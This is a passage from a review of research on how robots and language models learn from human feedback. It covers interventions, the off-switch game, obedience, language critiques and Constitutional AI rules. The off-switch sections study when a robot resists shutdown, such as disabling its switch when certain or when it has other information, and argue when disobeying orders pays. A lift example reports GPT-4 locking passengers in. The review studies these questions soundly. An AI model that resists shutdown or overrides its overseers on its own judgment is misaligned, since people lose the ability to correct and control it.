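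In the driving experiments, supervisors sometimes noticed a car slowly going wrong and deliberately waited to see whether it would recover. An older method, EIL, treats driving that nobody interrupts as good, so it learns from these delays that the car's mistakes were acceptable.

Zhu and colleagues instead ask the supervisor how late each intervention was, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or could no longer be prevented. They assume that people step in when the accumulated cost of the robot's mistakes exceeds what they currently tolerate. For a stretch of driving that led to an intervention and another that didn't, this gives

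cost of interrupted stretch > tolerance then ≥ tolerance during the other stretch ≥ cost of the other stretch

Ranking an uninterrupted stretch of driving above an interrupted one is valid only if the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the interrupted stretch. The learner then trains on such pairs with the Bradley–Terry model. A lack of intervention now means only that the driving was not bad enough for a supervisor that tolerant to step in, rather than that it was good.

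On a simulated motorway with human supervisors, cars trained in this way crashed or left the road in 34% of attempts. The rate was 85% for a method that only imitates the supervisor's actions and 100% for EIL. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' answers with the level of delay the supervisors had been asked to aim for, the rate rose to 58%, so the method tolerates inaccurate labels but performs worse with them. The method also learned from extra drives without a supervisor, in which every crash counted as a missed intervention. Without those drives, the rate was 50%. The method's advantage was smaller on a roundabout. At an intersection, it failed slightly less often than the other methods but did not complete the task more often.

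### The off-switch game

All of these methods assume that the stop signal works, but a more capable robot might be able to disable the button or act before anyone can reach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study when a robot would have a reason to do this. In their off-switch game, a robot wants to maximise the person's reward but is unsure how much its plan is worth to them. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

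Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that its plan is worth 10 points and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average. A person who knows what the plan is worth and never errs will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for their decision is worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot certain that the plan is good gains nothing by waiting.

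The person's choice has to depend on what the plan is worth. If they press the button at random half the time, waiting is worth only 2 points and the robot does better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for this trade-off when the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² · s − |μ| · P(override)

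Here s is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value rises, and P(override) is the chance that they reverse what the robot would have done by itself. Their example of a robot that shouldn't wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, so σ² is small. Whether the toddler pressed a big red button would depend little on how well the car was driving, so s is small too.

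A more uncertain robot has more reason to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against exaggerating the uncertainty. A robot that is too unsure of what people want can't pick a good plan to propose, and the loss grows with the number of plans it must choose from. The game also assumes that the switch is the robot's only source of information. If there were another, the robot might do best to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

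Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and allow any pattern of human error:

value of waiting = P(good) · P(allowed if good) · gain − P(bad) · P(allowed if bad) · loss

This makes it possible to separate needless stops from missed ones. For the plan above, the table shows how many needless stops the robot should accept before acting at once becomes the better choice:

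| Share of bad plans the person fails to stop | Waiting pays if they stop fewer than this share of good plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 90% | 6% |

If a bad plan loses five times as much as a good one gains, a robot that is 90% sure of its plan should still defer to a person who misses half of the bad plans and needlessly stops a fifth of the good ones. On average, the losses this person prevents outweigh the gains they block.

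### Learning what people want before deciding whether to ask

The original game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives it from data. The person first sends the robot comparisons, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses them to estimate the person's tastes, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep the old one or ask. The person has bounded rationality, here meaning that they have trouble telling similar recipes apart and may pick the worse one.

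Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a person who sometimes errs. Even an uncertain robot may do better not to defer if the person is too unreliable. If asking also carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never errs.

Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each sent 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred, even when it had learned little from the comparisons. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they calculated it only approximately. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't build such systems on models that don't measure uncertainty.

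The paper counts every decision not to ask as disabling the off switch, which overstates the danger. A robot that starts cooking without asking may still have a working off switch. The result does show that a robot with a single estimate expects no benefit from being stopped, which would matter if the robot could prevent it.

### Obeying an order that may be a mistake

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants from the orders and acts on that estimate. The paper proves that, with a correct model of the person, the best robot of the second type does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better if the person makes mistakes. As this second robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are right. The less reliable the person is, the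 more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn.

This argument for disobedience depends on the robot's model. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, either the first or the last action always scores at least as high as the middle one. If the middle action is to stand still, a person who wants the robot to stop must care about something other than these two features, but the robot will treat the order as a mistake whatever weights it learns.

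A robot that lacks a feature the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, and may do worse than one that obeys blindly. A robot with irrelevant extra features is more obedient, and in the experiments it still did better than one that obeys blindly. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include extra ones.

Whether a robot obeys also depends on how it estimates the reward. Suppose it picks the reward weights that make the person's orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot will follow the person's first order if any weights in its model could justify that order. Its actions also don't depend on the β it assumes. If such a robot would disobey a first order, its model is probably missing a feature, and Milli and colleagues use this as a signal that it should obey.

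It can make sense for a robot to obey a stop even when the stop is probably a mistake. Suppose the robot has the plan from the off-switch game, and the person overseeing it misses half of the bad plans and stops a fifth of the good ones. When this person presses the button, there is a 78% chance that the plan was good. But the robot should still stop, because continuing would be worth −3 points on average, given the 22% chance of losing 50. This assumes that stopping is harmless, which isn't true for a car in fast traffic.

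After obeying a stop, the robot can still propose the same plan again. If the person's errors are independent from one occasion to the next, doing so is worth about 0.8 points, compared with 0 for giving up the plan and −3 for carrying it out without asking. If the person misunderstands the plan and would stop it every time, the robot learns nothing new by asking again and needs another kind of feedback to find out why they object.

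## Instructions and descriptions in ordinary language

An owner who has to keep stopping the robot can also tell it what is wrong. "Keep off the rug" takes two seconds to say and, unlike a push or a button press, applies to rooms the robot hasn't seen yet. But the robot has to work out what the words refer to and how widely they apply, and if it gets either wrong, it can repeat the mistake in all of those rooms.

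Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, turned free-form messages into evidence about a reward in two steps. In their game, the learner has eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, and a person who knows the values then sends it chat messages. The learner first estimates how positive or negative a message is and which features it is about. "Good job" is about whatever the learner has just collected, "Top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" is about yellow objects. The learner then looks for feature values that fit

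sentiment = Σ (feature's share of what the message is about × feature's value) + noise

"I think Yellow is bad" had a sentiment of −16, which pulls the estimate for yellow towards −16. If the learner has just collected three pink squares and one blue circle, "good job" raises the estimates for both, though mostly for pink squares, even though the person may have been pleased about the squares and annoyed about the circle.

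### Literal and pragmatic listeners

An instruction, such as "go left", names an action. A description, such as "red ones are bad", gives the value of a feature. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) compared the two in a mushroom-picking game. A mushroom's reward is the value of its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) plus the value of its pattern (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1). Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, and the listener picks one.

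A literal listener takes an utterance u at face value:

- After an instruction, it takes the named action if it can and otherwise chooses at random.
- After a description, P(r | u) ∝ P(r) if u is true of the reward function r, and P(r | u) = 0 if not.

If the speaker says "take the spotted green one", which is the best kind of mushroom, the literal listener averages 0.75 points per later patch, because only a third of those patches contain that kind and the listener picks at random in the others. If the speaker says "green is +2" instead, the listener averages about 1.3 points out of a possible 1.75. But in the patch that the speaker can see, the listener always picks the best mushroom when given an instruction, and may not when given a description. Instructions are therefore better for a closely supervised robot, while descriptions are better for one that will act alone.

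A pragmatic listener asks why the speaker chose those words. It uses the same choice formula as for other feedback, with the things the speaker could have said as the choice set:

speaker: P(u | r) ∝ exp(β · U(u, r))

pragmatic listener: P(r | u) ∝ P(u | r) · P(r)

U(u, r) is the reward that a literal listener would earn after hearing u. It depends on the speaker's horizon H, which is the number of choices the speaker has in mind, including the present one:

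U(u, r) = (1/H) · (reward from the present choice) + (1 − 1/H) · (average reward from a later choice)

For example, suppose the robot can go left around a rug or right across it, and the owner says "go left" when they could also have said "go right" or "keep off rugs". The owner may mind the robot crossing any rug, may mind only about this one because it is wet, or may not mind at all and have misspoken. These three possibilities are equally likely at first. The right choice at a rug earns 1 point and the wrong one 0, and β is 4. In the last column, the listener considers horizons of 1 and 4 equally likely.

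| The owner minds about | Literal | Pragmatic, H = 1 | Pragmatic, H = 4 | Pragmatic, H unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rug | 33% | 49% | 16% | 32% |
| Only this rug | 33% | 49% | 60% | 55% |
| No rug | 33% | 2% | 24% | 13% |

The literal listener goes left and learns nothing about rugs. The pragmatic listener that assumes a horizon of 1 infers that the owner cares about this rug, but it can't tell whether they care about other rugs.

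With an assumed horizon of 4, the listener also draws a conclusion from what the owner didn't say. If the owner minded about every rug, "keep off rugs" would be worth 1 point per choice, while "go left" would be worth only ¼ + ¾ · ½, or 0.625, because a literal listener would guess at the next three rugs. The listener therefore concludes that the owner probably doesn't mind about other rugs. (It also takes the possibility of a slip more seriously, since misspeaking about one rug out of four loses little.) If the owner does mind about every rug but was only thinking about this room, the robot will confidently cross the next one, which a literal listener would avoid half the time. A listener that is unsure of the horizon barely changes its estimate for other rugs, ending at 32%.

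### Vague words and different views

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studied how a robot arm learns to carry a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. A language model picked out which parts of the robot's input mattered for each instruction. When the instructions were clear, 79% of the parts it picked were relevant. When they were vague, such as "Stay away" or just "Table", 53% were relevant, although the model still found 91% of the relevant parts. Vagueness mostly made the robot attend to irrelevant input, which is how it comes to mistake a coincidence for a preference.

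Clear words can also fail if the speaker and the listener see different things. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had people teach other people which coloured shapes to collect. All the teachers saw what each object was worth, but some could not see the colours and shapes that the learner saw. The table gives the learners' average scores:

| Teacher | Saw colours and shapes | Did not |
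|---|---|---|
| Sent chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrated | 98 | 105 |

People without a teacher also scored 59, so chat from a teacher with a different view did not help. These teachers resorted to messages about positions and single objects, such as "top left corner is the best", which are useless once the objects move. Demonstrations worked as well when the views differed, but they were less precise. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of any colour, while those who chatted with a teacher who shared their view learned that pink circles were the best.

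The ranking changes if the teacher lacks skill. In the simulations of *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), teaching through language held up better than demonstrations when the teacher was incompetent. This makes sense because someone who drives badly can still explain which side of the road to drive on.

### How widely a sentence applies

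Someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or the airline's name may just be an easy way to point out the flight they want. The example comes from Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. They collected 2,568 messages from a game in which one person had preferences about eight features of flights and another person had to book for them. Their learner assumes that speakers do some of both:

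P(u | r) = α · P(u, if the speaker is pointing out the best flight) + (1 − α) · P(u, if the speaker is describing r)

A speaker with an α of 1 cares only about the flights on the screen, much like one with a horizon of 1. Lin and colleagues tested how often the learner could predict a person's favourite among three new flights, which guessing would get right 33% of the time. The learner was right 52.8% of the time when it considered only which flight the speaker was pointing out, 57.8% when it treated every message as a description, and 59.1% when it allowed for both, with an α of 0.5.

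Allowing for both helps only slightly. Choosing whichever single reading worked better for each message would have given 62.9% accuracy, so the learner lost accuracy by not knowing which kind of message it had received. It also misidentified the flight in about a quarter of cases, and its predictions improved when Lin and colleagues made it skip those messages. Their test used the 91 games with the highest scores, so the results would probably be worse for people who express themselves less clearly.

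### What silence means

An owner who tells a robot to "keep off the rug" without mentioning the vase may not care about the vase, or may never have imagined that the robot would go near it. In the 2020 study with chat messages, Sumers and colleagues gave one version of their learner two rules of thumb for what people leave out. The learner treated a message with no praise or criticism, such as "pink circles", as praise. After each message, it also lowered its estimates for all the features the message didn't mention.

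They then recruited 148 people, each of whom taught one of three learners live. The literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, and the one with the two rules earned 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their own scores. The third learner, a neural network trained on earlier games, earned 35.0%. It misinterpreted criticism such as "yellow is bad" because its training data contained few such descriptions.

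The two rules helped most with descriptions. When the learners received only descriptions, taken from earlier games, the rules raised the score from 40.6% to 58.2%. The rule that lowers the estimates for everything unmentioned suits a game in which teachers mostly name the valuable objects, but it seems riskier in a home, where people often speak up only when something goes wrong. After a complaint about the rug, for example, it would lower the robot's estimate for the bare floor.

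### How far ahead the speaker was thinking

To test their model of speakers, Sumers and colleagues asked 99 people to act as mushroom guides. Each guide advised 28 tourists, who would each visit one, two or four patches. The guide could see only the first patch, and chose one instruction or description from a menu for each tourist. As the model predicts, guides favoured instructions for tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions for the others.

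The table shows how much different listeners would earn on average in a later patch, given what the guides said:

| Listener | Average reward (at most 1.75) |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers H from the words | 0.94 |

The last listener's advantage over the literal one came entirely from instructions. On average, it scored 0.423 points higher than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions and 0.067 points lower on the 1,569 descriptions. The gain on instructions is large partly because the literal listener learns nothing from an instruction about mushrooms the guide didn't name.

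The loss on descriptions probably comes from the model's wrong assumption that speakers care only about what the tourist picks and so exaggerate when that helps, for example by calling a feature +2 when it is worth +1. A pragmatic listener that hears "spotted is +1" therefore still treats other values as plausible. The guides almost always told the truth, so taking them at their word worked better. These descriptions also included a number, which left less for the listener to infer than a message like "pink circles" does.

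A wrong assumption about the horizon can do more harm. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated speakers who thought only about the patch in front of them. Pragmatic listeners that assumed a longer horizon did worse than the literal listener, because they treated advice about one patch as advice about mushrooms in general. Sumers and colleagues propose inferring the horizon together with the reward, as in the last column of the rug example. A listener that does this takes an instruction as a sign that the speaker was thinking about the present, so it drew more cautious conclusions and reliably did better than the literal one.

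Assuming too long a horizon was less harmful with the human guides. The listener that assumed a horizon of 4 still beat the literal one overall, perhaps because two thirds of the tourists visited more than one patch. Inferring the horizon even worked slightly better than knowing the number of patches, which suggests the guides didn't always plan as far ahead as the task called for.

Literal obedience had another drawback when the listeners could also learn from the mushrooms they picked. Fifty-seven percent of the instructions named a kind other than the best one, usually because the best kind wasn't in the patch. The literal listener went on picking the named mushroom whenever it could, even after finding out that another was probably better.

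### Whether it is safer to assume less cooperation

A pragmatic listener assumes that people choose their words to be helpful. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot wrongly makes this kind of assumption about demonstrations. It distinguishes literal people, who pursue their own reward, from pedagogic people, who act to teach the robot what the reward is.

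In their example, a robot watches someone to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes a literal person then thinks there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. A robot that assumes a pedagogic person is certain that it isn't. If the person is in fact literal and the grass is allowed, the second robot will be certain of the wrong answer half the time.

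Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairings always rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic person, robot that assumes a pedagogic person
2. pedagogic person, robot that assumes a literal person
3. literal person, robot that assumes a literal person
4. literal person, robot that assumes a pedagogic person

The proof has three steps. The first pairing is at least as good as the second because the robot responds as well as possible to the person it has. The second is at least as good as the third because, by definition, a pedagogic person teaches a robot that expects a literal person at least as well as a literal person does. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the robot is again responding as well as possible to the person it has. Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is therefore never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't.

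They then tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people, which Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had collected for *Showing versus Doing*. People crossed a grid on which tiles of three colours could be safe or dangerous, and some knew that another person would learn from their route. Those who knew returned an average of 1.38 times to places they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Going back makes sense as a way of showing that a tile is safe.

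The robot that assumed people were literal was more accurate than the robot that assumed they were teaching when people weren't teaching. Surprisingly, it was also slightly more accurate when they were, though that difference was not significant. Variation among people partly explains this result. Only 70% of those who were trying to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with this mixture of people, accuracy fell to 90% for the robot that assumed teaching and hardly changed for the other robot.

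Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people better can still lead to worse conclusions about the reward. It may be more accurate on behaviour that would have identified the reward anyway, but less accurate on ambiguous behaviour, which the robot needs the model to interpret.

The "literal" robot in these experiments still infers a reward from what people do, whereas the literal listener in the mushroom game infers nothing about the reward from an instruction, so these results don't show that robots should take language literally. The robot is closer to the pragmatic listener that assumes a horizon of 1, which earned less than the one that assumed a horizon of 4. Assuming less cooperation protects against confident mistakes, but it also discards much of the information in what people say. That loss seems worth accepting where a wrong generalisation could hurt someone. Elsewhere,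 it seems better for the learner to stay uncertain about how helpful the speaker is and adjust as it goes.

In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence* (Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues), 96 people tried to work out which of three objects a speaker meant. One speaker chose words with the listener's reasoning in mind, while the other used any word that was true. Listeners who assumed the second speaker had chosen words as the first did would misread a third of the ambiguous messages. They mostly kept making that assumption with both speakers, but they became less confident with the second. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people also asked an unreliable speaker more questions than a reliable one, while three language models from 2025 either asked hardly any questions or asked both speakers about equally often.

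Speakers can help listeners understand them by being more explicit. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) simulated a pragmatic listener that picked one image out of five. It was right 85.6% of the time when the speaker was as explicit as a literal listener would need, and 81.2% of the time when the speaker relied on it to infer what was left unsaid. The listener hadn't learned the meaning of every word perfectly, so a second word gave it another chance to identify the image.

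## Critiques and written rules read by language models

Guides in the mushroom game picked their messages from a menu, which made it easy to calculate what each message implied. Outside such games, people write critiques, which are comments on one particular output, and rules meant to cover many outputs. Developers increasingly use language models to interpret these texts and decide what should change. A language model captures far more of ordinary usage than a hand-built listener, but it can still interpret a message as its opposite. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to extract preferences from comments on film recommendations. The prompt has to specify that "The recommendations are not X" is a complaint from a user who wants X. A model that read "not comedies" as a dislike of comedies would learn the wrong preference.

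### From a remark to a changed reward

Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, turns written rules into training data. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first phase, a language model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer using a randomly drawn rule, and the first model revises the answer. After several rounds, developers train a new model on the revisions. In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn rule. The judge's choices then replace human comparisons in training.

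A critique can also become a score for part of an answer. In *Text2Grad* (2025), a language model marks the passages that a critique refers to, and the reward applies to those passages instead of the whole answer. In robotics, the language model can edit the list of features that the robot uses.

All three routes change how errors spread. Suppose 50 people label comparisons under a rule, and each has a 10% chance of misunderstanding it. About 10% of the labels will be wrong, but the majority of people will almost certainly be right. If a single judge model with the same 10% chance labels everything, it will probably understand the rule, but if it doesn't, the mistake will affect every label that depends on the rule. The expected error rate is the same, but the model's mistake is systematic, so more labels from that model won't correct it.

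### Critiques that name the wrong fault

Suppose a robot spills coffee because its grip is loose, and the owner writes "you're moving too fast". The robot slows down but still spills the coffee, and it wrongly learns that the owner prefers slow movement.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained to revise their answers in response to critiques may learn to follow any critique, even an incorrect one. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) tested a related problem by training models on about 10,000 examples with different kinds of critique. The table gives the models' scores on two hard mathematics tests.

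| Critiques used in training | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and relevant | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Generic | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Irrelevant | 18.3% | 6.7% |

Irrelevant critiques did worse than generic ones, by about three questions out of 40 on AMC23 but only a third of a question out of 30 on AIME24. The irrelevant critiques were not false, and a plausible but false diagnosis could do more harm. A model that had already trained on good critiques could ignore bad ones later, so bad critiques seem most dangerous during training.

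A wrong critique can also go unnoticed because the revised answer is correct. *Critique-RL* (2025) examined 600 critiques that had led a model to replace a wrong answer with a right one. In 3.8% of them, the critic had misjudged the original answer. If developers reward critics only for successful revisions, they reward these misjudgments too. The sample contained only successes, so it doesn't measure how often wrong critiques make an answer worse.

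A language model can attach even an accurate critique to the wrong words. *Text2Grad* reports that fewer than 3% of the model's annotations were faulty, mostly because the marked passage was too broad or only loosely connected to the critique. If a critique is about one date and the model marks the whole paragraph, training also penalises the correct sentences around the date. An automatic check removed passages that didn't appear in the answer, and the remaining errors had no measurable effect on training. But this check can't detect a mistaken critique if the passage it quotes does appear in the answer.

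### A remark about one case applied to all

A language model told "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" may also drop emojis from messages to friends. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this over-generalisation with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some situations. It compared a small language model's answers before and after the model received the feedback. For requests the feedback applied to, the score is how much better the new answers followed it, from −1 to 1. For other requests, the score is the size of that change in either direction.

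| Method | Relevant requests (higher is better) | Irrelevant requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Remark added to the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether the remark applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| C3PO, the researchers' method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt had told the model to apply the remark only where relevant. Making the model first reason about relevance halved the unwanted change, but it also made the model follow the remark less often in cases where it should have.

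C3PO uses a stronger language model, GPT-4, to generate requests that the remark applies to and similar requests that it doesn't. If the remark is about answering Python coding questions with code alone, a similar request that it shouldn't affect is whether Python or Julia is more popular. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset. The smaller model is then trained to prefer revised answers where the remark applies and to reproduce its old answers everywhere else. The method relies on GPT-4, rather than the person who made the remark, to determine where it applies, so if GPT-4 gets that wrong, the training reinforces the mistake.

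Stephan and colleagues gave relevant and irrelevant requests equal weight in their overall score, but most remarks apply to only a small share of what people ask for. If an unwanted change is as bad as a wanted one is good, adding a remark to the prompt does more good than harm only if the remark applies to at least 43% of requests. For C3PO, the threshold is 21%. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary use, because many of the irrelevant requests closely resembled relevant ones and the measure counts random differences between two answers as change. The model was also much weaker than current ones, so the ranking of the methods may be more informative than the scores.

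### Rules that conflict

Reasonable rules can favour different answers. He and colleagues point out that a rule favouring the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible" often conflicts with rules about safety. A rule favouring the reduction of long-term risks to humanity can also conflict with one about respecting people's privacy and independence.

Constitutional AI draws rules at random, so the number of rules on each side can decide such conflicts. Suppose six rules favour a frank answer, four favour a cautious one, and the judge always follows the rule it draws. The frank answer wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher. If the developers then add two reworded copies of a rule about caution, each side has six rules and the gap disappears, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much caution matters. The near-copies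 of a route across a room had the same effect on the learner's predictions.

### Rules that readers take differently

He et al. gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out because keeping them there longer might do more harm than good. The first law can justify both decisions, depending on what counts as harm.

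To measure how common such ambiguity is, they had five language models judge whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For two rules, including one that requires answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of cases.

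These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because one dissenter among five judges is enough to break a consensus. If each judge independently disagreed with the usual verdict 13% of the time, half of the cases would lack a consensus. To reach 85%, each judge would have to disagree with it about 32% of the time, which is still a lot. The rewording of the rules may also have contributed. The original rules asked which of two answers was better, whereas the adapted ones required a single answer to comply. A rule about desiring humanity's benefit doesn't apply to an answer about sorting a list, so judges have to guess what compliance means.

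Larger models disagree too. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check 5,000 answers against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found them in about 36%. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights. For example, the models disagreed about whether deliberately giving only some of the facts breaks a rule about being factual. People and models can disagree even more. In *SpecEval* (2025), the kappa between one human annotator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.15, though one pair is weak evidence about people in general.

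*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) cautions that when models behave differently under the same specification, the cause may be their training or abilities rather than a defect in the text. A defect that all the models resolve in the same way produces no disagreement, which is more worrying for reward learning because the labels look clean. All five judges that He and colleagues tested tended to read rules broadly, so they could agree and still be wrong about a rule that was meant narrowly.

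The same problem limits one of their remedies. When they told all the judges to use the same method of interpretation, such as sticking closely to the wording, the judges usually agreed more often, but they could have agreed on a reading that nobody intended. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing rules with cases that people from varied backgrounds have decided. These cases give the judge some evidence of what the rule's writers meant, which agreement among models can't provide.

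### Imprecise corrections to a robot arm

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested FLEX, a method that uses people's own words to change a robot's features. After each correction, a language model can make three kinds of edit. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen that feature to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance from a bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters.

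Twelve people typed corrections for a simulated arm that carried coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They saw the arm's current movement next to the desired one and corrected it in five successive scenes. Each person used FLEX and two competing methods, one that could only add features and one that could only remove them from a long initial list. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm. FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. The other methods got worse as they accumulated features that had nothing to do with what the person wanted. Participants rated FLEX better than both at understanding their intent, but not significantly easier to use.

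In separate tests in a grid world, FLEX made the wrong decision 8.6% of the time when adding features, 5.7% when widening them and 3.8% when removing them. If these errors are independent, about 17% of corrections lead to at least one wrong edit, and a series of five corrections has a 61% chance of doing so. Not every wrong edit changes the robot's route, but a robot that people correct for months will need some way to undo wrong edits.

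The preferences tested in the study also suited a language model, since most people would keep coffee away from electronics. The paper acknowledges that FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. If someone wants to protect one particular notebook for sentimental reasons, FLEX might start avoiding all paper. It also ignores differences of degree, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't increase the importance it gives to distance.

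### Asking and repairing

Defenders of language feedback can reply that misreadings matter less because language is easy to clarify and correct. A robot can ask what a sentence meant, and the person can take it back. A robot can also ask what a push meant, but it would need language to do so.

OpenAI's October 2026 version of the Model Spec relies on this advantage. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, so an instruction is strong evidence of intent but doesn't strictly limit what the person could want. For example, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model comparing job offers may consider that the user once asked for predictable hours, as long as it shows this assumption and lets the user correct it.

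Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), quotes an example in which a user orders chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should not place the order, with or without an allergy note, until it has asked the user whether to add one. In another example, the model should not treat a user's past statement "I'm a committed Democrat" as a request for slanted news. The Model Spec also forbids a model to treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

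Whether it is worthwhile for a model to ask what a user meant depends on how uncertain the model is. Suppose a user complains about emojis in an email to their boss, and the complaint is equally likely to apply to all messages or only to those to the boss. A wrong guess spoils 20 other messages and loses 1 point for each, so guessing loses 10 points on average. Asking loses 1 point for annoying the user, but if the answer is correct 90% of the time, the total expected loss falls to 3 points. Overconfidence keeps models from asking when they most need to. If a model is wrongly 95% sure of one reading, even a contrary answer would leave it 68% sure of that reading, so it has no reason to ask.

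The evidence on whether models ask at the right time is less encouraging. Unlike people, the 2025 models that Bila and colleagues tested didn't question an unreliable speaker noticeably more often than a reliable one. Newer models may do better, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. The disagreement that He and colleagues measured could help a system decide when to ask. The system could read a rule in several ways and ask a person when the readings lead to different verdicts.

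The case that mistakes in language feedback are easy to repair is stronger. In a sequence designed for the FLEX paper, a user mistakenly tells the robot to go near a bowl. Two scenes later, the bowl is next to a laptop, and the earlier instruction distorts the robot's route. The user says "Wait, ignore the bowl now", and FLEX removes the bowl feature. A learner that had only demonstrations or comparisons would need enough new examples to outweigh the old ones.

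But people can correct only the errors they notice. In the next scene, the robot has no feature for phones, but it avoids one because it lies close to the laptop. The user sees nothing wrong and praises the robot. The fault appears only when someone takes the laptop away and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. If the robot had asked earlier whether the user was worried about other electronics, it could have learned of that concern before putting the phone at risk.

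## Experiments that put errors through several kinds of feedback

Errors in different kinds of feedback, such as a push that tilts a cup and a critique that names the wrong fault, are hard to compare because researchers usually study them in different tasks with different learners. A few experiments keep the task and the learner the same and vary only the feedback. In the broadest of these, Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments and added noise to each kind.

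### Six kinds of feedback from one reward

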